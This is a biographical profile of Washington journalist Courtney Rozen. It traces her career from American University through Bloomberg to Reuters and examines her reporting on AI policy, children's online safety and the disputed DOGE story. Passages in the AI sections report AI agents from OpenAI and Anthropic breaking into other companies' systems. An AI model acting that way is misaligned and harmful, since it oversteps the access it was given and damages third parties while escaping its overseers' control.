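# Courtney Rozen's career as a Washington technology and AI policy reporter

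## Education and reporting posts, from American University to Reuters

Courtney Rozen is a journalist in Washington who covers US technology policy, including artificial intelligence (AI), for Reuters. Reuters is a wire service whose articles other outlets republish, so her byline often appears on the sites of newspapers that never employed her. She has had five beats since 2019: transportation, the Biden White House, the federal workforce, government efficiency and now technology.

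Rozen has covered technology policy for Reuters since early 2026. Roush (2026) announced the assignment on 5 February in *Reuters taps Rozen to cover tech policy*, published on Talking Biz News, a site that covers the business press. The article listed her first subjects as social media regulation, AI policy and children's online safety, and mentioned her particular interest in how the technology industry deals with the Trump administration and state governments. On Bluesky, where her posts run to 15 May 2026, Rozen (2026) described herself as a "Tech reporter at Reuters based in D.C." and added that she still sometimes wrote about federal workers. Biographies that describe her as a Bloomberg reporter are out of date.

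### American University

Rozen studied journalism at American University in Washington and spent much of her time there at The Eagle, the student newspaper. Her first major story for the paper was about Teach for America, an organisation that places graduates as teachers in poor districts. The university kept no records of where its graduates went, so she spent six weeks tracking down alumni who had joined, and in the process discovered a campus movement against the organisation. *Courtney Rozen ’19*, a student interview by Goldstein, also describes how Rozen spent a spring break covering the Republican and Democratic primary debates in Florida for USA Today College. She had asked to go after noticing that the debates fell during her break.

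Rozen covered student government in her first year, then edited student life and news, and became editor-in-chief in April 2017, according to *Sunshine State Standout*, a January 2018 profile by American University. As editor-in-chief, she led about 70 student journalists. On 1 May 2017, the first day of finals week, a national story broke on campus when someone hung bananas from nooses. Racist messages on the bananas targeted Taylor Dumpson, the first Black woman to lead the student government, and her historically Black sorority.

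The newsroom had closed for finals, but Rozen called reporters, editors and photographers back in. She asked them not to join the campus protests or repost a Facebook status supporting the sorority, because she thought either would compromise the coverage. Many readers objected. In September she defended the decision in The Eagle's *Letter from the editor* (2017), arguing that the paper's staff belonged to the community they covered but had to stand apart from it to report fairly. She also acknowledged that she wrote from a position of privilege, since the attack had not been aimed at her. That summer, a staff committee had drafted an ethics policy for the paper, working from more than a dozen professional ones, including those of NPR and The New York Times.

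Her year as editor ended in April 2018. In her farewell column, *Letter from the editor* (Rozen, 2018), she picked out two investigations from the year, one into an underground fraternity and one about six female professors who accused the provost of discrimination. She wrote that the paper had also reviewed its coverage of communities of color and found missteps.

The hate crime became the subject of her senior project, "The Perfect Storm", which The Eagle published on the first anniversary of the crime. National reporters had covered the event itself, but Rozen wanted to know how it had affected students and outsiders' view of the university. She spent four months on the reporting, interviewed nearly 40 people and searched school records for data, according to the Online News Association's *The Perfect Storm*. She used admissions data to see whether the attack had changed the number of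 African American applicants. She also examined how the campus and city police had handled the investigation, and interviewed Dumpson. Jack Stringer, the paper's web editor and a data science student, designed the page with its audio, graphics and animations.

The Online News Association named the project a finalist for its David Teeuwen Student Journalism Award, in the category for large newsrooms. The project drew a small audience, with 1,104 unique page views in its first week on a site that typically got about 10,000 a week, but readers stayed for almost eight minutes on average. American University's *Coverage of Campus Hate Crime Earns Student National Recognition* gives the fullest account of the question behind the project, but it dates the hate crime to 17 May, while Rozen's letter and the award entry both give 1 May. It also says she started the project after graduating, which the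 publication date makes very unlikely.

Outside The Eagle, Rozen interned for the website of NBC4, a Washington television station. A class project done in partnership with the station, on the difficulties of international and immigrant students, helped her get the internship. In *Challenges and Teamwork at NBC4*, she describes writing for the web, cutting broadcast packages and sorting through wire stories. One of her pieces, about shops running sales against Amazon's Prime Day, ran on the sites of all 13 NBC-owned stations. Another was about a group of Virginia high schoolers who built a competition robot for a team of Iranian teenagers. Sanctions had kept the parts from reaching Iran, so the Iranians sent their designs over Skype.

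Rozen was due to finish her bachelor's degree in journalism, with a minor in Spanish, at American University in May 2018. Within months she had started a master's there in journalism and public affairs, on the investigative track. She turned a semester-long assignment in the program into a published article. According to Perri's *Student work moves beyond the classroom*, Rozen began with the efforts of US cities and travel agencies to attract Chinese tourists, narrowed the topic to Washington over three months, and pitched the draft to DCist, a local news site.

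DCist's *An Inside Look at the Effort to Lure Chinese Tourists to D.C.* came out in December 2018, during a pause in the US trade war with China. It reported that 324,000 Chinese tourists visited the city in 2017, 98 percent more than in 2013, and spent over $650 million. The article described the city's efforts to attract them, including mayoral trips to China, lobbying for direct flights and a program that certified hotels as welcoming to Chinese guests. It also examined whether the trade dispute was undoing those efforts. Flights from Dulles airport to Beijing were still at least 68 percent full, but in a Temple University researcher's survey of 1,700 Chinese citizens, more than 40 percent of those aware of the dispute said it made them less inclined to visit.

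Rozen probably completed her master's in 2019. Perri still described her as a master's student that January, and she joined Bloomberg Government afterward, probably later that year.

### Bloomberg Government and Bloomberg Law

Bloomberg has several newsrooms that people often confuse. Bloomberg News is the company's wire service, which writes for investors and the general public. Bloomberg Government and Bloomberg Law are subscription services from a separate arm, Bloomberg Industry Group. Bloomberg Government focuses on Congress and the federal agencies, while Bloomberg Law focuses on the legal profession. Most of the group's readers are lawyers, and the rest include lobbyists, tax practitioners, union officials and congressional staff. The two services share articles, so a Bloomberg Government reporter's work can appear on Bloomberg Law's site. Rozen worked for each of them in turn.

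Rozen started on transportation at Bloomberg Government, where the staff page listed her as covering the Department of Transportation and transportation policy on Capitol Hill. On her portfolio page from those years, she wrote that she regularly questioned lawmakers on policy, worked on investigative stories in her remaining time, and discussed her longer pieces on Bloomberg Radio. Investigative Reporters and Editors, a professional association, gave her a scholarship to its 2020 conference.

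Rozen next covered the White House, reporting on the Biden administration for four years, according to Roush (2025) in *Reuters hires Rozen to cover government efficiency*. Roush highlights three pieces from that time: a report on a Justice Department inquiry into COVID test fraud, another on the launch of a lottery for Venezuelan migrants, and an investigation of a US civil rights watchdog. A hiring notice like this is good evidence of who hired a reporter and when, but it mentions only successes, so it is poor evidence of the quality of the reporting, which is better judged from the articles themselves.

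The COVID story grew out of a Biden administration programme that mailed free tests to households. In February 2023 Rozen reported on its chaotic rollout and on the administration's refusal to release records about it. She combined tips that came in after that article with local news reports and found that scammers had billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for unwanted tests in at least 10 states. A senior health-care prosecutor at the Justice Department then confirmed to her that an investigation was under way, which the department had not discussed before. This account comes from the Azbee Awards' *Free Covid Tests Are Back. New Fraud Schemes to Follow*, a trade-press prize entry that the publisher wrote to impress the judges. However, an excerpt from the June article in a law firm's notice, Epstein Becker & Green's *Arthur Fried Quoted in DOJ Probing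 COVID Test Fraud*, supports the main points. In it, the prosecutor speaks on condition of anonymity because the investigation was continuing, and says that fraudsters had even billed for tests in the names of dead people.

Rozen returned to the subject in October 2023, after the administration had announced $600 million for more free tests. In *Return of Free Covid Tests Poised to Unleash New Wave of Fraud*, she explained how the scheme worked. A supplier bought or otherwise obtained Medicare patients' ID numbers, sent them tests they had not requested, and charged Medicare, which pays claims first and checks them later. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two people had paid a marketing firm $85,000 for thousands of patients' details and collected more than $2.6 million in under a year. Both pleaded not guilty. In Alabama, a laboratory whose supposed customers included at least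 591 dead people allegedly took in $14 million at $94 a test, although federal officials had said they would pay suppliers $12 for an at-home rapid test.

The article's best material concerns a retired Florida firefighter who had received more than 60 test kits in 10 months, some from a company whose manager owned a home less than a mile from his. Rozen obtained body-camera video of city officials questioning the manager at his office about more than 20 complaints. He answered that 20 was not many for a business with 250,000 patients, and insisted that all of them had asked for the tests. Officials referred the matter to the state attorney general, whose office closed its investigation and forwarded the file to federal investigators. None of the agencies took public action against the manager. The Azbee judges gave the three articles a Regional Bronze Award for government coverage in the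 Mid-Atlantic region, a modest honor from outside the company.

The lottery mentioned in the hiring notice was most likely part of a programme that let migrants enter the US if someone there would sponsor them. Rozen had covered the programme from the start. *Venezuelan Program Sets Up Test Run for Other Migrants (Correct)*, which she wrote with Gilmer in October 2022, described its first version, under which up to 24,000 Venezuelans with American sponsors could live and work in the country for two years. It was modelled on a similar arrangement for Ukrainians, which had already brought in 67,000 people. A former Biden aide told the reporters that the Venezuelan programme was a test case for other South American migrants. The article also reported that advocates for immigrants liked the sponsorship but were angry that the government would turn back to Mexico any Venezuelan who tried to cross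 the border instead, while some conservatives wanted tighter borders and no new legal route.

The government later opened the programme to Cubans, Haitians and Nicaraguans. On 12 May 2023 a homeland security official announced that a random draw would decide half of the places, as Global News' *U.S. introduces lottery system for parole processes of refugees* (2023) reported. Applicants still needed a supporter in the US whom the immigration agency had vetted and had to apply from outside the country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Updates Review Procedure for the Processes for Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans*.

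The notice describes Rozen's third piece as an investigation of how a civil rights watchdog failed women harmed by doctors, which matches Bloomberg Law's *Women Harmed by Doctors, Then Failed by US Civil Rights Watchdog* (2024), published on 28 August. It opens with Kira Dixon Johnson, a Black woman who gave birth by cesarean section at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Her husband saw blood in her catheter bag and pressed the staff for help, but hours passed before they took her to an operating room. She died about 12 hours after the birth, with three liters of blood in her abdomen. Loyola Marymount University's *Women Harmed by Doctors, Then Failed by U.S. Civil Rights Watchdog* (2024) records that the article also quoted Brietta Clark, a health law professor and the dean of the university's law school.

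Roush writes that the investigation led officials to revive their inquiry into a doctor accused of sex discrimination. If so, that is the most consequential reported result of her Bloomberg work, but the claim rests on one sentence in the hiring notice, which does not include the doctor's name or the outcome of the inquiry.

By spring 2025 Rozen had left the White House beat. An American University alumni newsletter described her as covering labor at Bloomberg Industry Group, with a focus on the federal workforce and layoffs. This job, at Bloomberg Law, lasted only a few months. The 2026 notice omits it and lists Reuters directly after her coverage of the Biden White House, which is probably why some short biographies leave it out.

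### Reuters

Reuters hired Rozen in June 2025 to cover government efficiency. Much of the subject was already familiar to her, as it included federal workers and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that President Donald Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk first led. She covered the beat for about seven months before moving to technology policy.

In spring 2026, Rozen posted mostly about children's online safety, one of the three subjects Reuters had given her that February. Seventeen of the 20 posts on her Bluesky feed between 5 March and 15 May concerned children and technology. The one post about AI concerned a Reuters report on banks hurrying to fix weaknesses that Anthropic's model Mythos had identified. Posts are a rough guide to a reporter's workload, and this period included a major trial in Los Angeles over whether Meta and Google had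 designed social media apps that harmed young users. Rozen posted on 23 March that the jurors were struggling to agree about one defendant, and two days later that they had found both companies liable for negligence and awarded $3 million in damages, 70 percent of it from Meta. In May she shared a Reuters report that the same two companies had turned to the Girl Scouts, Highlights Magazine and Sesame Street to deflect scrutiny of their effect on children's mental health.

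## Reporting on AI policy under Biden and Trump

### Biden's measures, for Bloomberg

Rozen wrote about AI well before Reuters moved her to technology policy in February 2026. While covering the Biden White House for Bloomberg, she co-wrote three articles about federal plans for software and AI. In the first, which Insurance Journal carried in March 2023, she and Katrina Manson reported that a forthcoming national cybersecurity strategy would hold software makers responsible for hacks. The White House published the strategy that month, but making companies liable required a law, which Congress had not passed when Biden left office.

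On 30 October 2023, Rozen and Akayla Gardner reported that Biden had signed a sweeping executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so the next president can cancel it without one, as Trump did in January 2025. Klare writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump also told senior officials to end every measure Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models.

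In the third article, from January 2024, which Fortune republished, Rozen and Mackenzie Hawkins reported that the administration wanted cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, to investigate and report foreign clients developing AI on their platforms. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring this but had not made it final when Biden's term ended.

### Children's online safety

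Rozen's first large story on the Reuters technology beat had little to do with AI. She and her colleagues Dawn Chmielewski and Jody Godoy reported the March 2026 negligence verdict against Meta and Google in Los Angeles. Rozen added on Bluesky that the jury had faulted both companies for failing to warn of the dangers of Instagram and YouTube. A day earlier she had posted that a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child sexual exploitation and user safety. In May she and Dietrich Knauth reported that Meta had settled the first case due for trial over what young people's mental health problems cost schools. It is unclear whether she worked on the 14 May Reuters report about Meta and Google funding children's groups such as the Girl Scouts. She posted it as new, but her post does not name a writer, and she also shares articles from colleagues and other newspapers.

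### Government access to new models

From May, Rozen wrote mostly about whether the government should examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, before their release. In April the AI company Anthropic had limited the release of one such model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That alarmed some officials in an administration that had until then tried to minimize regulation.

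On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a team of scientists in the Commerce Department, announced that Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI would let it test new models before release. Rozen and Aditya Soni covered the announcement in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), which Insurance Journal ran the next day. They relied on the center's announcement and company statements, with no unnamed sources, so readers could check nearly all of it. They also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, under Biden, when the center had a different name. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safety guardrails.

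In a companion piece, *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, Rozen and Godoy reported that the scientists concentrated on risks they could demonstrate, such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The scientists also wanted to stop adversaries from using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or from corrupting the data used to train American models. OpenAI was working with them on a model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had provided documents on its safety mechanisms as well as access to models, and Google promised access to its proprietary models and data.

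Microsoft did not specify which models it would submit, and xAI did not respond. Neither article addresses what the center could do about a model that did badly, which is a larger gap. Later in May, Rozen and two colleagues noticed that details of the agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Neither the department nor the White House answered when Reuters asked why.

The 5 May story also shows why a wire reporter's bylines are hard to count. Soni (2026) wrote the first version from Bengaluru with help from another reporter there, before any of the three companies had responded, and Rozen was not credited. By the time Insurance Journal republished the story, Rozen's name was on it, Microsoft had issued a statement and Google had declined to comment. Wire services update a story through the day, and each client publishes whichever version it picks up. A newspaper's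 archive can therefore omit a reporter who contributed later, or name only one reporter on a story for which three were eventually credited.

### The order that Trump did not sign on time

On 20 May Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw reported that Trump was likely to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity as soon as the next day. Two unnamed sources said the order would create a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing certain models. One of them said the framework would ask developers to give the government their models 90 days before public release, and to give banks and other critical infrastructure providers early access. A third unnamed source, familiar with the planning, described who in the White House had worked on the order and said the White House was trying to bring the heads of AI companies to a signing ceremony. An earlier version of the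 article, by Freifeld and Rozen alone, lacks this last detail.

The reporters presented the order as a possible middle ground between two groups of Trump supporters. Populists such as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and organizer Amy Kremer wanted mandatory government tests for the most capable models. Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's lead AI official until March, resisted mandatory rules. Kremer told the reporters that calling for new regulation went against her political views, but AI companies could not be trusted to protect the public. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit often aligned with the technology industry, argued that holding models back would give the US only a short-term advantage over its adversaries. A White House spokesperson called any discussion of the policy's details "speculation".

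Trump postponed the signing ceremony planned for the next day because he worried that the order could weaken the American lead in AI, and he signed an order on 2 June instead. *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026), published by Rozen's former employer, Bloomberg Government, had given the same expected date as Reuters. The postponed ceremony suggests that the two newsrooms' sources had described a real plan and that Trump changed it at the last moment. The matching reports alone would not show this, because both newsrooms may have talked to the same officials.

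The report was more accurate about the order's contents. The order Trump signed was voluntary, as the sources had said. It gave agencies up to 30 days to test a model, not the 90 that Reuters had reported, but Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) confirms that an earlier version had allowed up to 90. The Reuters figure, which came from a single unnamed person, was therefore right when it was published but out of date two weeks later. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models for national security risks*, an Associated Press story, notes that it was not immediately clear how much the two versions differed.

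The May article was informative as an account of a draft order, including who had written it and what each side wanted. But anyone who planned around its date or its 90-day period would have been misled, even though the article said "as soon as". This is normal in reporting on a decision that one person can still reverse.

The signed text is Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack and to decide which models counted as a "covered frontier model", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The secrecy left outsiders with few documents to check, which mattered for Rozen's later reporting.

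### Two bills in the House

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Rozen reported on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. She wrote the first version of the story alone, from a copy of a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. David Shepardson joined her for the fuller version, Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026), which added reactions and covered the White House's own efforts to override state rules.

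The draft separated the development of AI models from their use. States could no longer require developers to test a model before releasing it, but they could still regulate what people and companies did with AI. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology firms, praised the draft and called for a national standard. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the draft ignored discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and AI companions, and that it would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Many of the problems it listed involve how people use AI, which states could still have regulated, so the complaint is stronger against the draft as a national framework than against its limits on state power.

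Rozen and Shepardson did not mention that the override would last only three years, a detail in the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The omission is significant because states could regulate again when the override expired, unless Congress took further action. They also did not give the draft's name, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which appears in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But they clearly explained what states could and could not do. The issue soon became more concrete, and by August, as Mintz reported, Illinois had become the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

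Rozen covered the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, when Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records for investigators. These details come from *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), an announcement by Lieu's office meant to win support.

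The announcement quotes only supporters, including Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the 20 May Reuters article, the reporters disclosed that Carson helped run a network of political committees with funding from Anthropic. Lieu's office left that out, although Anthropic is one of the companies the bill would probably regulate.

The act was still a proposal on 8 September, when *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, discussed it. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). His support for the idea does not necessarily extend to this bill.

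### The voluntary cybersecurity tests

By August Anthropic had disclosed that its models, too, had hacked into other companies' systems, and the tests Trump had ordered in June had become urgent. In *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing*, published on 3 August under her sole byline, Rozen (2026) reported that the administration had finalised the tests and planned to discuss them with AI companies the next day. The tests would measure how well the most advanced American models could hack, and developers could choose whether to take part.

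Rozen gave a source for each company's invitation. A Meta spokesperson confirmed Meta's, a person familiar with the matter described Anthropic's, and the technology publication The Information had reported OpenAI's and Google's. A White House official, whom she did not name, said the tests were ready. She noted that the official did not immediately provide the metrics or say how the government would report results and whether it would make any of them public. Without that note, readers might have taken "finalised" to mean that the public could now see how the tests worked.

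The next day she reported that the tests would exclude open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model themselves. A model can be both "frontier", which describes how capable it is, and "open-weight", which describes how its developer releases it. The exclusion matters because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for these models than for models that a company runs on its own servers and can still correct or withdraw.

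Rozen cited two sources for the exclusion of open-weight models from the tests and five for the meeting between officials and companies. The five sources for the meeting do not make the exclusion any more likely. The difference in numbers is unsurprising, since staff at several companies and in the White House would have known about the meeting, while far fewer people would have known how the government had designed the tests. Meta had also already confirmed its invitation on the record. A reader could treat the meeting as settled and the exclusion as probable, pending a published rule or an official's confirmation.

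If both sources heard about the exclusion from the same official, a mistake by that official would mislead them both. Their employers might also have an interest in how the public understood the rule, and readers cannot judge that without knowing who the sources were. On 6 August Rozen and a colleague repeated only that a few models would be subject to the tests, which is consistent with the exclusion but does not confirm it.

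### Who gets the blame

That day, Rozen and her colleague Alexandra Alper reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed his ties to the technology industry for the administration's limited response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Bannon told them that the companies and White House staff were too close. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said Trump thought the billionaires who owned AI companies were on his side. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called Trump "asleep at the wheel" in a social media post, and Kremer accused the industry of building a moat around the White House.

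This was the best documented of her August articles. The critics were named, and election filings supported the donation figures. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc, a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a stake in OpenAI, and its two founders gave $12 million after Trump's second inauguration. The reporters also named industry figures who had taken government jobs, and noted that two of them, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had since left.

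The filings confirm the donations but not their influence on the response to the hacks, for which the article relies on critics' opinions. Wyden and Casar had an obvious reason to attack a Republican president three months before the midterm elections, though Bannon and Kremer did not. There is also some evidence against the theory that the donations influenced the response. The administration had introduced the tests in June, after the donations and over the objections of people like Andreessen, although in a voluntary form that suited the industry. The White House, OpenAI and most of the donors did not respond to Reuters, so the article's only defence of the administration is a summary of Sacks's argument that rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

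### The Senate talks

On 11 September, Rozen reported on Senate negotiations that could have replaced the voluntary approach with law. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a proposed "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon.

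She again attributed each part separately. Two Senate aides described the duty of care and the limits on states, one aide and another source described the power to block a release, and an aide and a lobbyist involved in the talks described the role of the courts. Aides and lobbyists often talk to reporters to test an idea or to sink it, so their accounts call for some caution, but named senators confirmed that talks were under way. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, wrote that he was working on legislation with Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Neither confirmed the duty of care or the power to block a release, and Rozen wrote that everything was still under negotiation. She also warned that Congress had few working days left before the midterms.

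Three days later, another outlet covered the story with less of that caution. Stan (2026) titled the article *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, although the senators had not yet agreed on a bill. By October, Hashim and Irwin thought the Thune and Klobuchar proposal was still far from a deal. Meanwhile, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting their House legislation as the FRONTIER Act.

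The White House kept to its voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump announced an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to police themselves (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). In October he created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

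## The report that DOGE had disbanded, and the government's objection

Rozen's most disputed article came from the beat she covered before technology. On 23 November 2025, she reported for Reuters that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had disbanded eight months early. DOGE called the story fake news, Elon Musk accused Reuters of lying, and the White House listed Rozen on a web page of "media offenders". Much of the dispute was about what "DOGE" meant, because the name referred to several things.

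### DOGE and OPM

Trump signed the order creating DOGE on his first day back in office. According to Sanders (2026), he renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology team from the Obama years, the US DOGE Service. He set up a temporary organisation inside it to pursue his efficiency agenda until 4 July 2026, and told agency heads to form their own DOGE teams.

ProPublica described Musk's people, who pushed the layoffs and contract cancellations, as almost walled off from the older technology team. It reported that Amy Gleason, the acting administrator, ran only the technology team, which was the smaller group.

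The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is much older than DOGE, is the federal government's human resources agency. It issues hiring guidance to other agencies and publishes the official count of federal workers. Its director, Scott Kupor, was Rozen's main source for the DOGE story.

### Layoffs and headcounts

Rozen was already covering federal workforce cuts for Bloomberg Law. In February 2025 she reported that the administration planned to lay off at least 40 percent of the staff of the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for buyers with small down payments or weak credit. Two people familiar with the plans gave her the figure, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Mortgage Insurer to Lay Off About Half Its Workforce* (2025). Bloomberg Law had earlier reported that the insurer's parent, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, would lose half its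 workforce. Antonio Gaines, a union president, said on the record that those cuts would reach the insurer too.

A HUD spokeswoman called the reporting "not accurate" and declined to elaborate. The department was slightly more specific with CNN. In Delouya's *America's largest mortgage insurer denies report that its staff will be halved*, a spokesperson denied that the insurer would cut "about half" its workforce but would not say whether layoffs were coming. "About half" was the headline's figure, while Rozen's sources had said at least 40 percent, so the denial did not contradict most of what she had reported.

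HUD as a whole seems to have stopped short of the planned 50 percent cut. It had lost more than a quarter of its staff by January 2026, Rozen reported in *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The Education Department had the largest decline of any major agency, at just over 45 percent, according to Congress's auditor, GAO (2026). Neither source gives a separate figure for the mortgage insurer.

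The January story put the federal workforce at 2.1 million and, more interestingly, showed how little the cuts had saved. The government had spent close to $244 billion on salaries since Trump's return, 3 percent more than in the same period under Biden. Some of that spending may be temporary. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that close to 140,000 workers accepted an offer to resign later in the year and take paid leave until then. Many of them therefore stayed on the payroll for months after they stopped working.

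Rozen returned to the subject on 4 March 2026, a month after Reuters had moved her to technology, reporting from OPM data that the civilian workforce had shrunk by 12 percent between September 2024 and January 2026. The Treasury lost 24 percent of its staff and Health and Human Services 20 percent, while Homeland Security, which handles immigration enforcement, grew by less than 1 percent. Most of those who left under Trump resigned or retired early, and a smaller share were laid off. Some of the resignations and early retirements were not entirely voluntary, since the email offering the buyout warned that the administration could not fully assure staff that their positions would survive.

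Two other analyses support the 12 percent figure. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026) gives headcounts of 2,313,216 and 2,035,344 for the two dates, a drop of 12 percent, though it relies on the same OPM data. Counting from September 2024 may attribute to Trump some departures from Biden's last months, but GAO counted from December 2024 and still found a drop of more than 11 percent across 22 large agencies.

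### The exclusive of 23 November 2025

Reuters' *DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) opens by stating that DOGE had disbanded. When Reuters asked Kupor about DOGE's status earlier that month, he replied, "That doesn't exist." Rozen reported that he also said DOGE was no longer a "centralized entity", and described these as the administration's first public comments on the end of DOGE.

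The longer text of her report in The Independent, *Musk's DOGE 'doesn't exist' anymore with eight months left on charter*, adds that OPM had taken over many of DOGE's functions, according to Kupor and documents that Reuters reviewed but did not describe. Kupor also said that the government-wide hiring freeze had ended and that there was no longer a target for reductions. It also reports that Trump often spoke of DOGE in the past tense and that Gleason had been advising the health secretary since March while keeping her DOGE title.

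Rozen traced several former DOGE staff to new jobs, mostly through court filings and agency websites. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, ran the National Design Studio, a new body set up to improve government websites, and Edward Coristine was recruiting for it. Zachary Terrell had become chief technology officer at the health department, and Rachel Riley was chief of the Office of Naval Research. Jeremy Lewin, who had helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development, oversaw foreign aid at the State Department. Scott Langmack was building AI tools for the White House budget office to identify regulations to scrap.

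Rozen discussed the story the next day in a WTOP radio interview, *DOGE quietly disbands 8 months ahead of schedule*. She said reporters had watched DOGE "fizzle out" over a couple of months, but no official had confirmed it on the record until Kupor did. She plainly did not think the downsizing was over, since she said that former DOGE staff were still working on its goals inside agencies and that Congress had barred further layoffs only until 30 January. But she told the station that Kupor had said DOGE "had disbanded", which goes further than either remark Reuters quoted from him.

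### The objections

Kupor objected on X the same day the article appeared. Phillips (2025), in *White House Denies Reports DOGE Doesn't Exist Anymore*, quotes his complaint that Reuters had "spliced" his full comments across paragraphs to "create a grabbing headline". He wrote that DOGE "may not have centralized leadership" under the US DOGE Service, but that its principles remained "alive and well". He listed those principles as deregulation, eliminating fraud and waste, reshaping the workforce and making efficiency a priority. He added that DOGE had started these changes and that the agencies, OPM and the White House budget office would now work together to make them permanent.

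The US DOGE Service posted that Trump's order was still in effect and that the service was still modernising government software. It added a meme reading "I'm alive", according to Dille. DOGE's own account followed on the evening of 24 November, calling the story "fake news" and saying DOGE had terminated 78 wasteful contracts the week before and saved $335 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk and DOGE reject Reuters report as 'lies' and 'fake news'*. Musk wrote that Reuters "lies relentlessly".

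On 28 November the White House launched a web page listing journalists and articles it objected to, with labels such as "lie" and "bias", according to DW's *White House launches tracker to call out 'media offenders'* (2025). The White House names Rozen on the page, labels her article a "Lie", and says she falsely reported that DOGE had disbanded. Under "The Truth", it says that DOGE's men and women were still at work and had in recent days announced $475 million in savings and eliminated 78 contracts. The entry was still up when the White House added a later one accusing reporters of snubbing the Artemis II astronauts. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, objected to the whole page in *Trump administration's 'media bias' list raises alarm, CPJ says* (2025), arguing that it misrepresented journalists' work and seemed designed to undermine independent reporting.

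Reuters does not appear to have answered publicly. The Washington Examiner and The Epoch Times both asked it for comment, and neither article includes a reply. Reuters had not corrected or clarified the story when The Daily Beast published *Zombie DOGE Back From Dead With Promise to Continue Reign of Terror* shortly after DOGE's rebuttal.

### Whether a central body still existed

Defense One's *DOGE is no longer a 'centralized entity,' personnel chief says* (2025) provides the most useful independent check, though it relies on a single unnamed person familiar with the US DOGE Service. That person said that the service still had about 50 employees, but that the temporary organisation had been down to one or two people in recent months. This account fits a White House plan for the government shutdown that listed 45 DOGE employees, if the plan was counting the technology team, as Defense One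 thought likely. Schneid (2025), in *DOGE disbanded*, took the 45 to be DOGE's remaining staff, which would suggest that the operation was considerably less empty.

Other officials described DOGE much as Kupor had. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told lawmakers in June 2025 that DOGE's leadership was decentralised and lay with agency heads. After the Reuters story, Gregory Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, said that DOGE was no longer a centralised entity and that its workers reported to the agencies, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). There is therefore strong evidence, most of it from the administration, that DOGE had stopped running as a central operation.

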